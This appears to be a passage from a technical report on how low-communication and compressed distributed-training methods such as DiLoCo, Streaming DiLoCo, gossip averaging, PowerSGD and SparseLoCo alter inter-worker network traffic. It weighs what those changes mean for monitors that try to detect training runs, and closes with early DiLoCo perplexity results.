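So worker size matters more than H to an inspector with access to the switches inside a site. With large workers, the inspector can find the ordinary training signature at any H. For a model small enough to train on single servers, the signature shrinks to one exchange every H steps. Developers also have some reason to use fewer, larger workers, since Horoi and colleagues report that model quality falls as the number of workers or H increases.

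### Changing H during a run

The table above assumes a constant H, but Stich's theorem allows the gaps between exchanges to vary as long as none is longer than H. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to save communication. Developers normally lower the learning rate during training, so inner steps get smaller and the copies drift less over the same number of steps. Stich's bound on drift contains η²H², which suggests that when the learning rate halves, H can double without loosening the bound.

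AutoLoCo doesn't rely on a formula like this. After each exchange, it measures how far the workers moved and how well they agreed:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖²

C = N ‖Δ‖² / D

The bars denote the length of a vector, Δ is the average of the workers' changes, and D is now the mean squared size of those changes. C equals N if the changes are identical, about 1 if they are equally large but unrelated, and 0 if they cancel out.

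AutoLoCo adjusts D for the learning rates used during the interval and compares both measurements with recent intervals of the accepted length. It then calculates a score z from whichever is worse, an unusually large movement or an unusually low agreement, in units of the normal variation. The score determines the next interval:

| Score z | What AutoLoCo does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | May try a longer interval |
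| 1.5 to 2.5 | Keeps H as it is |
| 2.5 to 4 | Divides H by 1.2 if this happens twice in a row |
| Above 4 | Divides H by 1.5 immediately |

In the pretraining experiments, AutoLoCo could only change H in multiples of 50, within a range of 250 to 750, and a longer interval had to pass a trial before AutoLoCo adopted it. The method also adjusts the outer learning rate and momentum to suit longer intervals, but this does not affect the traffic.

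The main pretraining run lasted 50,000 steps. It had seven intervals of 500 steps, five each of 550, 600, 650 and 700, then 45 of 750, and a last one of 250. That makes 73 exchanges, compared with 100 for DiLoCo at a constant H of 500. Each exchange was as large as in DiLoCo, and measured network traffic fell by 26.5%, close to the 27% drop in the number of exchanges. The extra messages that control the intervals added only about 40 kilobytes per round.

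At two seconds per step, the time between exchanges would have grown from about 17 minutes to 25. A detector that searched the whole run for one fixed period would do slightly worse than on plain DiLoCo, because two thirds of the run used the same interval and each increase was 10% or less. Change-point detection should work better. No interval was shorter than the one before it except the last, so the run doesn't show how irregular the timing becomes when AutoLoCo has to cut H repeatedly.

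He, Zhang and colleagues also tested a schedule that departs further from a fixed rhythm, with intervals that grow from 10 steps to 990 in increments of 10. In the running example, the gaps would grow from 20 seconds to 33 minutes, each 20 seconds longer than the one before. As under AutoLoCo, all the workers use the same H within an interval, so they still stop and exchange their updates together.

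## What fragmented and asynchronous updates do to traffic

Plain DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each one still covers the whole model and involves all the workers at about the same time. Later methods also change the size and timing of the exchanges, and some change which machines communicate. None of them removes the traffic inside a large worker, so the calculations below cover only the links between workers. They use the running example of eight workers, a model of 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, and inner steps of two seconds.

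### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) splits the model into fragments and synchronizes one at a time. The workers still synchronize each fragment once every H inner steps, but at its own offset within that cycle. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the first is due at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350.

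When a fragment is due, the workers go through four stages:

1. Each worker calculates how far its copy of the fragment has moved since they last synchronized it.
2. The workers start an all-reduce to average these changes.
3. They continue with their inner steps while the data travels.
4. After τ steps, each worker uses the average to take an outer step from the fragment's last synchronized values. It then mixes the result, θ′, with its current copy, θᵢ:

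θᵢ ← α θᵢ + (1 − α) θ′

With α = 0, the worker discards any changes it made to the fragment while the data was travelling, and with α = 1, it ignores the other workers.

The third stage overlaps computation with each exchange, so the chips don't pause. In plain DiLoCo, they stand idle during the exchange, which can last minutes on a slow link. Their power use presumably drops at the same time, which would help an observer who reads counters on the machines.

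Suppose the eight workers split the model into 20 equal fragments and keep H = 100. A fragment is then due every five steps, or 10 seconds. Each fragment has 500 million parameters, or 1 GB, so each worker sends 2 × 7/8 × 1 GB = 1.75 GB. If the transfer takes two steps, or 4 seconds:

peak rate = 1.75 GB × 8 bits per byte / 4 s = 3.5 Gb/s

average rate = 1.75 GB × 8 bits per byte / 10 s = 1.4 Gb/s

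The average traffic rate is the same as in plain DiLoCo because the workers still send 35 GB per cycle. But the peak is only 2.5 times the average, and a 3.5 Gb/s link is fast enough. Plain DiLoCo would need 80 seconds for each exchange over that link.

The measured peak falls only if something slows the transfer. On an uncongested 400 Gb/s link, the 1.75 GB could still cross at full speed in 35 milliseconds. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues use "peak bandwidth" to mean the amount of data the workers exchange at a given moment, which falls by a factor of eight in a model with 24 layers and three layers per fragment. Their number describes the capacity the network needs, so an observer on a faster network may measure a much higher rate.

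Fragments also make the exchanges more frequent. A one-minute flow record, which would usually miss plain DiLoCo's exchanges, would contain about six fragment exchanges. A monitor like Huawei Cloud's could therefore group the workers from a much shorter record. The exchanges also happen at very regular intervals because the schedule is fixed before training starts. A detector that looks for large bursts would do worse on this traffic than on plain DiLoCo's, but one that looks for repetition should do better if it can detect the smaller transfers.

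The workers don't need to be exactly synchronized. Each can have its own τ, so two workers of different speeds can send their changes at the same step but at slightly different times, and apply the average at different steps. The paper recommends an overlap of at most five inner steps, so the workers in the example could be up to about 10 seconds apart.

Other methods overlap communication with computation for much longer. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) keeps two versions of the model and alternates between them. While the workers take H steps from one version, they exchange and average the changes they made to the other, so the transfer can take a whole interval. In the running example, sending 35 GB over 200 seconds would produce a steady 1.4 Gb/s with no bursts. On a fast link, the same algorithm could produce a 0.7-second burst every 200 seconds, like plain DiLoCo.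 Overlap sets a deadline for the transfer, but the network and its software determine how long it takes.

### Why fragment sizes matter

The example assumed 20 equal fragments, but real models don't divide so evenly. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares three ways of splitting them.

*Layer fragments* consist of whole transformer layers, the repeated blocks that make up most of a language model. Everything else, including the embedding table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, goes into one separate fragment. If a model has fewer fragments than there are steps in a cycle, some steps pass without a transfer. In the paper's example, a model with an embedding table and two layers has three fragments, so with H = 5, two of the five steps have no transfer. Traffic therefore comes in a few large bursts with gaps between them.

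*Tensor fragments* use smaller units. Each layer contains several tensors, or tables of parameters, and this method assigns them to the fragments in turn. There are enough tensors to send something at every step, but some fragments are much larger than others, so the bursts remain uneven.

*Balanced tensor fragments* fix most of this with a rule that sorts the tensors from largest to smallest and puts each one into whichever fragment is smallest so far. For example, tensors of sizes 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 would form three fragments of sizes 12, 11 and 11. The largest fragment is at most 4/3 as large as it would be under the best possible division of whole tensors.

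The embedding table is an exception because it is a single, very large tensor. In the paper's models with 5 and 9 billion parameters, it had its own fragment under all three methods, which was significantly larger than the others. So even balanced fragments would produce one unusually large transfer per cycle, which an observer could use to work out the cycle's length. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team also tried splitting individual tensors, which makes the sizes more even, but left this out of the final experiments because it complicated implementation and debugging.

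Those experiments used 24 fragments and H = 24, with each transfer overlapping two steps. At every step, therefore, one fragment leaves each worker and another arrives, and two are in transit at any time. With these settings, a worker in the running example would send 20 GB / 24 = 0.83 GB every two seconds, an average of 3.3 Gb/s. This is higher than in the Streaming DiLoCo example because the workers synchronize each fragment about four times as often.

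The traffic pattern an observer sees depends on the link's speed. If each transfer takes the full two steps, successive transfers overlap and the traffic is almost constant, apart from the embedding table. If the link is faster, a small burst occurs every two seconds, at the same interval as in data parallelism but with about 2% of the data. Detecting this pattern would require measurements several times per second. One-minute readings like those in *SAKURAONE* would average 30 bursts into one number.

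### Workers that do not wait for each other

A slow worker can still hold up the others in Streaming DiLoCo, because an all-reduce needs every worker's contribution. *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (Liu, Chhaparia et al., 2024) studies asynchronous local SGD, in which a worker sends its changes to a central server as soon as it finishes its inner steps. The server applies them immediately and returns the current model, and the worker starts again. If two other workers update the model while a worker is training, that worker's changes are based on a model that is two updates old, a lag called staleness.

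Suppose one worker takes 2 seconds per inner step and another takes 2.5. With H = 100, and ignoring transfer time, the first contacts the server every 200 seconds and the second every 250, so they do so at the same time only once every 1,000 seconds. An observer on either worker's link would still record regular bursts of 20 GB in each direction, much as in plain DiLoCo with a server. The observer would have to compare the two links to see that the workers follow different schedules. A method like Alibaba Cloud's, which groups network cards by the frequency of their bursts, could put these workers into separate groups. But both send data to the same server, so flow records with addresses would still connect them.

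The load on the server changes more, because workers running at different speeds mostly send it 20 GB at a time instead of 160 GB at once. If all eight workers start together and run at the same speed, they also finish together, and the traffic is as synchronized as before.

Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues found that staleness was a problem for training, and two of their remedies bring the workers back into step. The first is a grace period. When one worker finishes, the server waits briefly in case another is about to, and then gives both the same new model. The second adjusts the number of inner steps to each worker's speed:

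steps for a worker = H × (its speed / the fastest worker's speed), rounded down

The worker that takes 2.5 seconds per step would now run 80 steps instead of 100, so both workers would finish after 200 seconds. Controlling staleness this way removes much of the irregularity that asynchronous training would otherwise cause. A third remedy, which updates the server's momentum less often, has no direct effect on the traffic. These conclusions about traffic follow from the algorithm. The experiments simulated finishing times from the speeds of real devices and didn't measure network traffic.

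Exchanges can also become irregular while the workers stay synchronized. Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Sync Is Safe*, study DiLoCo on machines that also answer users' requests. Exchanges slow the answers, so their scheduler chooses when to start each one. After 128 inner steps, it starts calculating a score that rises with training progress and falls with the load on the network, the inference service and storage. It begins the exchange when the average score is above zero, or after 512 steps at the latest.

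In the running example, the gaps between exchanges would vary between about 4 and 17 minutes. A detector searching for one fixed period would probably fail, although the same machines would still exchange equally large updates at the same time. The exchanges would also tend to fall in quiet periods for inference, which could make them easier to pick out. Twelftree and colleagues tested the scheduler on a single server with eight GPUs and measured response times, so the effect on traffic between sites is also a deduction.

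### From an all-reduce to a hub

Decoupled DiLoCo combines fragments with asynchronous training. Its workers, which the paper calls learners, exchange fragments with a central synchronizer, or *syncer*. The purpose is to keep a large training run going when some of its chips fail. Each learner repeats three actions without waiting for anyone:

1. It takes an inner step.
2. It sends the syncer a short report with its step count and, for each fragment, the number of steps and tokens since the last update.
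3. If a new version of any fragment has arrived, it replaces its own copy.

The syncer follows a separate loop. When a fragment is due, it does the following:

1. It waits until at least K learners have reported. K is the minimum quorum, and in most of the paper's experiments it is 1.
2. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for other learners. This is the grace window.
3. It fetches the fragment from the learners that have reported, and merges their changes.
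4. It takes an outer step and sends the new version to the learners.

The spare time is what remains of the overlap after the necessary work:

spare time = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

With two-second steps and τ = 2, the overlap lasts 4 seconds. If reaching the quorum takes 0.5 seconds and synchronizing the fragment takes 1.5 seconds, the grace window must be shorter than the remaining 2 seconds.

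Fast learners process more data between updates, so the syncer gives each learner a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that has processed half as many tokens as another, with the same number of tokens per step, gets half the weight. The weighting doesn't change the amount of traffic, since a slow learner's fragment is as large as a fast one's.

In a ring all-reduce, one failed worker can stop the whole exchange. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a learner normally communicates only with the syncer. If a learner fails, traffic stops on its link but continues on the other seven. Simultaneous pauses, which would help an observer identify the machines in one job, therefore become less common.

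But the traffic to the hub is a stable pattern. Each learner exchanges fragments of known sizes with the same partner, at nearly every step, for the whole run. The short reports add another regular signal. Unlike INTELLECT-1's heartbeats, which follow the clock, they follow the training steps. An observer who could isolate them could time each learner's steps, even if the fragments formed a steady stream.

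The grace window also makes more of the learners' transfers happen at the same time. The paper shows timelines of the chips' operations, recorded during a run in which some learners were faster than others. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the syncer usually collected a fragment from one learner at a time, but with the window it collected from a significant number at once.

An all-reduce also remains within the syncer, which is split into shards, one per learner. The shards run on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, and they use the all-reduce to merge each fragment. In the running example, each of eight shards in a ring would send 1.46 GB every two seconds, or 5.8 Gb/s. An inspector who monitored only the AI chips would miss this exchange.

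The traffic between sites depends on where the shards are. If they are all in one place, the links between sites carry the traffic between learners and hub. If each shard is next to its learner, the fragments stay inside the site and the all-reduce crosses between sites. The paper's bandwidth calculations assume a ring all-reduce between data centres, which fits the second arrangement better. In that arrangement, an observer would find a ring of sites with small exchanges at every step and no obvious hub.

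The set of machines is less stable than in an ordinary job. In some of the paper's experiments, the number of learners rose from 4 to as many as 16 when spare chips became available, and later fell again. A learner that joins, or returns after a long failure, copies the model and its optimizer data from another learner. The copied data is three times the size of the model, or 60 GB at 2 bytes per value. Learners communicate directly only in this case, and the result is a large transfer between machines that had not exchanged data before.

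### Gossip averaging

In gossip averaging, each worker averages its values with one or a few others and changes partners from round to round, whereas a hub gives every worker the same partner. In the simplest version, the workers form random pairs, and each pair averages its two copies of the model.

In general, worker i replaces its value v with a weighted average:

vᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

If every weight is 1/N, this is the same average that an all-reduce calculates. In pairwise gossip, a worker weights its own copy and its partner's by 1/2 and all others by 0. The copies still differ afterwards, but one random pairing of N workers reduces their squared distance from the overall average to, on average, (N − 2)/[2(N − 1)] of its previous value. For eight workers, that is 43%.

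*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) splits each DiLoCo exchange into two parts so that workers spend less time waiting. At the start of a round, the workers begin averaging their parameters in the background while they take their H inner steps. At the end, they may pause to average the changes from those steps. Each worker then takes an outer step from the averaged parameters, using the averaged changes. Either part can be an all-reduce or a pairwise exchange, and developers can omit one of them.

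In a pairwise exchange, each worker sends its partner a full copy, which is 20 GB in the running example. With H = 100, the main variants would produce this much traffic:

| Variant | During the inner steps | After the inner steps | Sent per worker and round | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DiLoCo | Nothing | All-reduce | 35 GB | 1.4 Gb/s |
| Gossip only | Pairwise exchange | Pairwise exchange | 40 GB | 1.6 Gb/s |
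| Background all-reduce | All-reduce | Nothing | 35 GB | 1.4 Gb/s |
| All-reduce and gossip | All-reduce | Pairwise exchange | 55 GB | 2.2 Gb/s |

The gossip variants all send at least as much data as plain DiLoCo. Their advantage is that they send more of it while the chips are computing. Two of them also keep an all-reduce among all the workers, so the familiar pattern of which workers exchange data remains.

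The gossip-only variant does change that pattern. In any one exchange, the eight workers form four separate pairs, which an observer might mistake for four small jobs. But if a monitor treats all machines linked by a chain of transfers as one job, two independent random pairings connect all eight workers 46% of the time. This variant makes two pairings per round, so a record of a few rounds should usually reveal the whole group. A detector that expected fixed pairs would miss that the set of workers stays the same as the pairs change.

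Gossip doesn't require the workers to act at different times either. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) has each worker average with one or two random partners per round, and gives workers with slow connections fewer inner steps so that all workers finish a round at about the same time. With two-second steps, a worker that needs 20 seconds for its exchange could take 30 inner steps and one that needs 40 seconds could take 20, and both would finish in 80 seconds. The workers are still more loosely synchronized than in an all-reduce, because a slow connection delays only that worker's current partners.

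### The methods compared

The table compares the traffic each method produces on the links between workers. An asterisk marks entries supported by measurements on real machines, including measurements described in earlier sections. The other entries are deductions from the algorithms.

| Method | Total volume | Peak rate | Regular timing | Stable set of machines | Simultaneous action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
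| Data parallelism | Very high* | Up to link speed* | Every step* | Yes* | Yes* |
| Plain DiLoCo | Lower by a factor of H | Up to link speed | Every H steps* | Yes | Yes |
| Streaming DiLoCo | As in plain DiLoCo for the same H | Lower if transfers are spread out | More frequent, on a fixed schedule | Yes | Yes, within a few steps |
| Asynchronous local SGD | Similar to plain DiLoCo | Up to link speed per worker; usually less data at once for the server | Each worker has its own rhythm | Yes, around a server | Only if workers adjust their step counts |
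| Decoupled DiLoCo | Low, depending on H | Lower if transfers are spread out | Every step in the published setup* | Mostly; learners can join or leave | Partly, because of the grace window* |
| Gossip-only DiLoCo | Slightly above plain DiLoCo | Up to link speed; background transfers can be slower | About every H steps | Same group, changing pairs | Roughly |

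## What compressed updates do to traffic

The methods described so far send each value of an update at 2 bytes. Compression makes the update itself smaller. Developers can apply it to the gradient at every step of ordinary data parallelism, or to the changes that DiLoCo workers exchange once every H steps. The effect on traffic depends partly on the compressed format, because a ring all-reduce only works if the workers can add up the values as they pass them around the ring.

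### Three ways to shrink an update

*Quantization* uses fewer bits for each value. Suppose an update consists of four values:

(0.82, −0.31, 0.07, −0.55)

With 2 bits, a worker can distinguish only four levels, say −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. It rounds each value to the nearest level and sends

(0.75, −0.25, 0.25, −0.75)

The original takes 64 bits at 16 bits per value, and the compressed version takes 8. The worker also has to send the spacing of the levels, but thousands of values can share it. Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard, Donchev et al.) uses a 4-bit format with one bit for the sign and three for an exponent, which in effect rounds each value to a power of two.

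*Sparsification* sends only some of the values. The usual rule, top-k, selects the k values furthest from zero. With k = 2, the worker sends 0.82 and −0.55 along with their positions, and the other workers treat the rest as zero. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2017) was an early and extreme version that sent only the largest 0.1% of gradient values.

*Low-rank compression* relies on most of a model's parameters forming matrices. In a matrix with the rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9), every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3). A worker can send that row and the multipliers (2, 1, 3), six numbers instead of nine. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A rank-r approximation of a matrix with n rows and m columns takes r(n + m) numbers instead of nm, so at rank 4, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix shrinks by a factor of 512. Real gradients don't fit this pattern exactly, so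 the approximation loses some information.

The best-known low-rank method is that of Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2019), in *PowerSGD*. All workers start with the same thin matrix Q, which has r columns. For each gradient matrix M, they then do the following:

1. Each worker calculates P = MQ, and an all-reduce averages the results.
2. The workers rescale the columns of P and make them perpendicular to one another.
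3. Each worker calculates a new Q = MᵀP, and a second all-reduce averages the results.
4. The workers use PQᵀ as the average gradient, and keep Q as the starting point for the next step.

*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) lists typical compression ratios of 2 to 32 for quantization, 50 to 100 for top-k and 32 to 256 for PowerSGD.

### Error feedback

All three approaches discard part of the update. With error feedback, each worker stores the discarded part and adds it to its next update. If g is the new update, e the stored error and C the compression, the rule is

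p = g + e

send C(p)

e ← p − C(p)

Here are two rounds for a worker that sends only the largest of three values:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New update, g | (0.9, 0.5, −0.2) | (0.6, 0.5, −0.2) |
| Stored error, e | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, −0.2) |
| Sum, p | (0.9, 0.5, −0.2) | (0.6, 1.0, −0.4) |
| Sent, C(p) | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0, 1.0, 0) |
| New stored error | (0, 0.5, −0.2) | (0.6, 0, −0.4) |

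The two updates add up to (1.5, 1.0, −0.4), and the worker has sent (0.9, 1.0, 0). The difference is the error the worker still stores. This holds after any number of rounds, so as long as the stored error stays small, the model's total change stays close to the sum of the updates. Without error feedback, the worker would have sent the first value both times and discarded the second.

*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) gives a simple convex function on which training with only the signs of the gradient can't converge at any step size. It proves that error feedback restores convergence, for signs and for other kinds of compression. But *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves that PowerSGD can fail to converge even with error feedback, presumably because a reused Q can keep missing the same part of the gradient.

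Error feedback sends small values late. When Lin, Han and colleagues sent 0.1% of the gradient, most parameters were updated only once every 600 to 1,000 steps. A network observer would not see this delay, because the workers still exchanged data at every step.

### Smaller bursts with the same timing

Suppose the eight workers in the running example use ordinary data parallelism but compress each gradient to 4 bits per value. If the exchange is as efficient as a ring all-reduce, each worker sends 8.75 GB every two seconds instead of 35 GB. Its average rate falls from 140 to 35 Gb/s. On a 400 Gb/s link, each burst peaks at the same rate but lasts 0.175 seconds instead of 0.7.

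The other traits don't change. The same eight workers still exchange data together at every step. With 100-fold compression, each worker would send 0.35 GB per step, an average of 1.4 Gb/s. Plain DiLoCo with H = 100 has the same average but sends one large burst every 100 steps instead of a small one at every step. Monitors like those of Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud should still find the training steps if the small bursts stand out from other traffic.

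Compression could make gradient traffic harder for a monitor to identify by size. For ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter model, the data-parallel volume was about 67 times the pipeline volume, so compressing the data-parallel traffic 64-fold would make the two about equal. LLMPrism instead checks whether a pair's flows vary in size, and gradient flows would still vary if compression shrank every layer's gradients by the same factor.

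The size of the bursts can also change during a run. Lin, Han and colleagues began by dropping 75% of the values and raised the share in stages to 99.9%, so the bursts would have shrunk over the first few passes through the data. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) tested PowerSGD on a language model in *DeMo* and had to leave the first 1,000 steps uncompressed to keep training stable. At two seconds per step, that would give an observer 33 minutes of full-sized bursts. According to *ZipCCL* (2026), lossless compression saves more as training progresses, so bursts can shrink even when no data is discarded.

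### Why compression ratios overstate the saving

A sparse update must include the position of each value as well as the value itself. Lin, Han and colleagues used 32 bits for each value and 16 bits for the number of zeros before it. Sending 0.1% of the values therefore reduces the data by a factor of at most 667, not 1,000. They reported compression ratios of 597 and 277 for two image models.

Positions take up a larger share of an update when the values are sent in fewer bits. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) divide matrices into blocks of 4,096 parameters and, in one of their main settings, send the 128 largest values in each block at 2 bits each. Written out directly, a position within a block takes 12 bits, six times as many as its value. Their encoding reduces this to 6.6 bits, against a theoretical minimum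 of 6.3. The update for the 10-billion-parameter model would then be 0.34 GB, a 60-fold reduction. Counting only the values, the reduction would be 256-fold.

Many compressed formats also don't work in a ring. If one worker selects positions 1 and 4 and the next selects 2 and 4, their sum has three non-zero values, so the message grows as it travels. With quantization, the sum of two 4-bit values may not fit into 4 bits, and the worker has to round it again before passing it on. *Echo* (2026) notes that the number of roundings in such a ring grows with the number of GPUs. *DynamiQ* (Han, Vargaftik and colleagues, 2026) presents a quantization method designed for this repeated adding.

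The simplest alternative is an all-gather, in which every worker receives all the compressed updates and adds them up itself. With N workers, an update of M bytes and a compression ratio of c, each worker sends or forwards (N − 1)M/c bytes. An uncompressed ring all-reduce sends 2(N − 1)M/N. The real saving is therefore

2c/N

With 4-bit values and eight workers, the ratio is 2 × 4/8 = 1, so compression saves nothing. Each compressed update is 5 GB, and 7 × 5 GB is 35 GB, the same amount the uncompressed ring sends. With 64 workers, compression would make the traffic eight times larger.

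*AGoQ* (2026) avoids this growth by assigning each worker one part of the gradient. The worker collects that part from all the others in an 8-bit format, adds it up at higher precision and distributes the result. If both stages use compressed values, the traffic volume is the same as in a ring that could add compressed values. But in the first stage, each of eight workers sends data directly to the other seven, so an observer would find 28 communicating pairs among the same eight workers, instead of the eight pairs in a ring.

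PowerSGD can use an ordinary all-reduce because adding two gradients and then multiplying by Q gives the same result as multiplying each by Q and then adding. Each gradient matrix takes two small all-reduces instead of one large one, since the workers need the average P before they can calculate the new Q.

Compression also takes computing time. When Vogels and colleagues trained an image model on 16 GPUs, top-k reduced the data sent per pass through the training set from 1,023 MB to 32 MB, but each step took 444 milliseconds instead of 312. PowerSGD at rank 2 sent 8 MB and took 239 milliseconds per step. Compression would therefore slightly lengthen or shorten the interval between bursts, but there would still be one exchange per step.

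*On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared compressed and uncompressed training in more than 200 data-centre setups and found that compression was faster in only six. For one image model, compressing and decompressing took 16 to 130 milliseconds, while the backward pass took 122. Compression also competed with the backward pass for the GPU, so waiting until it finished worked better. Compressing afterwards would delay the traffic, since uncompressed training normally starts sending gradients during the backward pass.

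Those tests used older GPUs and 10 Gb/s networks, but the problem remains. *ZipCCL* describes the same obstacle for lossless compression, and *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* (2024) adds that aggressive compression can speed up each step but still make a model take longer to reach a given accuracy. Papers on newer methods such as DynamiQ report faster training, but developers still have a much stronger reason to compress on slow links. In Agarwal and colleagues' model of one 64-GPU job, PowerSGD sped up training only when bandwidth was below 8.2 Gb/s.

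### Compression with infrequent synchronization

DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges and compression reduces the size of each one, so the savings multiply. With H = 100 and 4-bit values, the running example gives

average rate = 140 Gb/s / (100 × 4) = 0.35 Gb/s

compared with 1.4 Gb/s for plain DiLoCo. In the Streaming DiLoCo example with 20 fragments, each worker would send 0.44 GB per fragment instead of 1.75 GB. Over four seconds, the peak falls from 3.5 Gb/s to about 0.9. Both results assume an exchange as efficient as a ring all-reduce, and leave out overheads. The time between exchanges is the same as without compression.

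Douillard, Donchev and colleagues calculate the combined effect for a model with a billion parameters. Over 25 billion tokens, data parallelism would exchange 441 terabytes and their method 1.1 terabytes, a 400-fold reduction. Their method adds up the 4-bit values at 32-bit precision after workers receive them. With a simple all-gather, this could cancel the reduction from compression for eight workers, but their experiments mostly used two, for which 2c/N is still 4.

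Infrequent synchronization also reduces the computation needed for compression, because workers compress once per interval instead of at every step. Sarfi and colleagues put the extra computation at 0.03% with H = 15.

### DeMo, SparseLoCo and LoRDO

*SCAPE* (2026) sorts compression methods into the same three families and places DeMo with Deep Gradient Compression, since both use sparsification. DeMo keeps a momentum of past gradients and compresses that instead of the gradient itself. At every step, each worker does the following for each block of parameters:

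1. It adds its new gradient to its own momentum: m ← βm + g.
2. It applies a cosine transform, which rewrites the block as a sum of wave patterns, and selects the k largest coefficients.
3. It converts these coefficients back into ordinary values and subtracts some or all of the result from m.
4. It exchanges the coefficients with the other workers, averages them, converts the average back and updates the model.

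The third stage is a form of error feedback, because m retains whatever the worker hasn't sent. The transform lets a few coefficients change every parameter in the block.

Keeping 32 coefficients from each block of 4,096 (k = 32) gives a nominal compression ratio of 128. But in Peng and colleagues' 300-million-parameter model, each GPU sent 29.9 MB per step instead of 636.9 MB, a 21-fold reduction. These figures imply that each coefficient sent took about 12 bytes, compared with 2 for an uncompressed value. The update size that Sarfi and colleagues give for the same setting implies only 2.5 bytes per coefficient and a 102-fold reduction.

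Each worker also needs everyone else's coefficients, so it receives more as the group grows. For eight workers, Peng and colleagues report that traffic falls by a factor of 128 for sending but only 16 for receiving, not counting the coefficients' positions. If workers exchanged updates through a central store, an observer would therefore see each worker receive much more than it sent, whereas in an ordinary all-reduce the two amounts are equal.

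SparseLoCo, which Sarfi and colleagues introduced, applies top-k and quantization to the changes in DiLoCo. After H inner steps, worker i calculates its change Δᵢ, and then

eᵢ ← β eᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = Q(top-k(eᵢ))

eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ

θ ← θ − γ (1/N) Σⱼ sⱼ

Here Q is the quantization, and β, normally 0.95, makes old errors fade. The method drops DiLoCo's outer momentum because the stored error has a similar effect, carrying part of earlier changes into later rounds. Each worker sends a fixed number of values per block, so its messages should be almost the same size in every round.

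Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 512 million parameters and eight workers. The last column multiplies the number of exchanges by the size of one worker's update, leaving out any forwarding:

| Method | Exchanges | Size of update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,494 GB |
| DeMo, 0.78% of coefficients | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB |
| DiLoCo, H = 15, 8 bits | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB |
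| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 3.12% of values | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB |

DeMo sends less data in total than DiLoCo but produces 15 times as many repeated bursts for a detector to find. SparseLoCo produces few bursts, and they are small. In the running example with H = 100, each SparseLoCo worker would send 2.35 GB every 200 seconds in an all-gather, or 0.09 Gb/s on average. Each burst would last 47 milliseconds on a 400 Gb/s link. Developers have used SparseLoCo well beyond small tests, including to train the 72-billion-parameter model in *Covenant-72B* (2026).

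SparseLoCo also works with fragments. Sarfi and colleagues split a billion-parameter model into three fragments, which reduced the largest exchange from 35 MB to 11.7 MB. Exchanges came every 5 steps instead of every 15, so the total sent stayed the same.

LoRDO (Jovanović, Iacob et al., 2026) uses low-rank compression mainly to save memory. Adam's two running averages normally take up twice as much memory as the model. Each worker projects its gradients onto a small number of directions, adds what the projection discards to the next gradient, and keeps running averages only for the projected gradients. When the workers synchronize, they average their parameter changes and their running averages, and use the average parameter change to choose new directions.

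If the workers moved the model only along the chosen directions, the average change would contain no other directions, and the workers would choose the same ones again. LoRDO prevents this by mixing some of the full gradient into each inner step. The parameter change then no longer fits into a low-rank format, so the workers have to send it in full.

For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix at rank 256, each running average is an eighth of the size of the full matrix. A LoRDO worker therefore sends 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25 times as much as a plain DiLoCo worker, which doesn't send its running averages. In the running example, average traffic would rise from 1.4 to 1.75 Gb/s. LoRDO still sends less than methods that send both running averages in full. Jovanović and colleagues report about 25 times less communication than full-rank data parallelism, with an interval of 32 steps. Since 32/1.25 is about 26, the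 infrequent exchanges account for the whole reduction.

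## Training experiments on the cost in model quality and compute

All of these methods reduce traffic by letting workers' copies of the model differ for a while or by delaying or discarding part of their updates. Either could produce a worse model, which the developer would have to accept or pay for more computation to improve. Researchers estimate these effects by training the same model with ordinary data parallelism and with the lower-traffic method, then comparing the results.

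The experiments mostly compare *loss*, which is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.7 is a perplexity of about 15, meaning the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. At that level, a 1% rise in loss raises perplexity by nearly 3%, so percentage changes in loss and perplexity aren't interchangeable.

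### The first DiLoCo experiment

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters that had already trained for 24,000 steps. Eight workers each trained for 64,000 more steps, with an exchange every 500 steps. Together they processed about 268 billion tokens in this phase.

| Continued training | Steps | Compute and data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 64,000 | 1× | 16.23 |
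| Data parallelism, batches 8 times as large | 64,000 | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 64,000 | 8× | 15.02 |
| Original batch size, 8 times as many steps | 512,000 | 8× | 14.72 |

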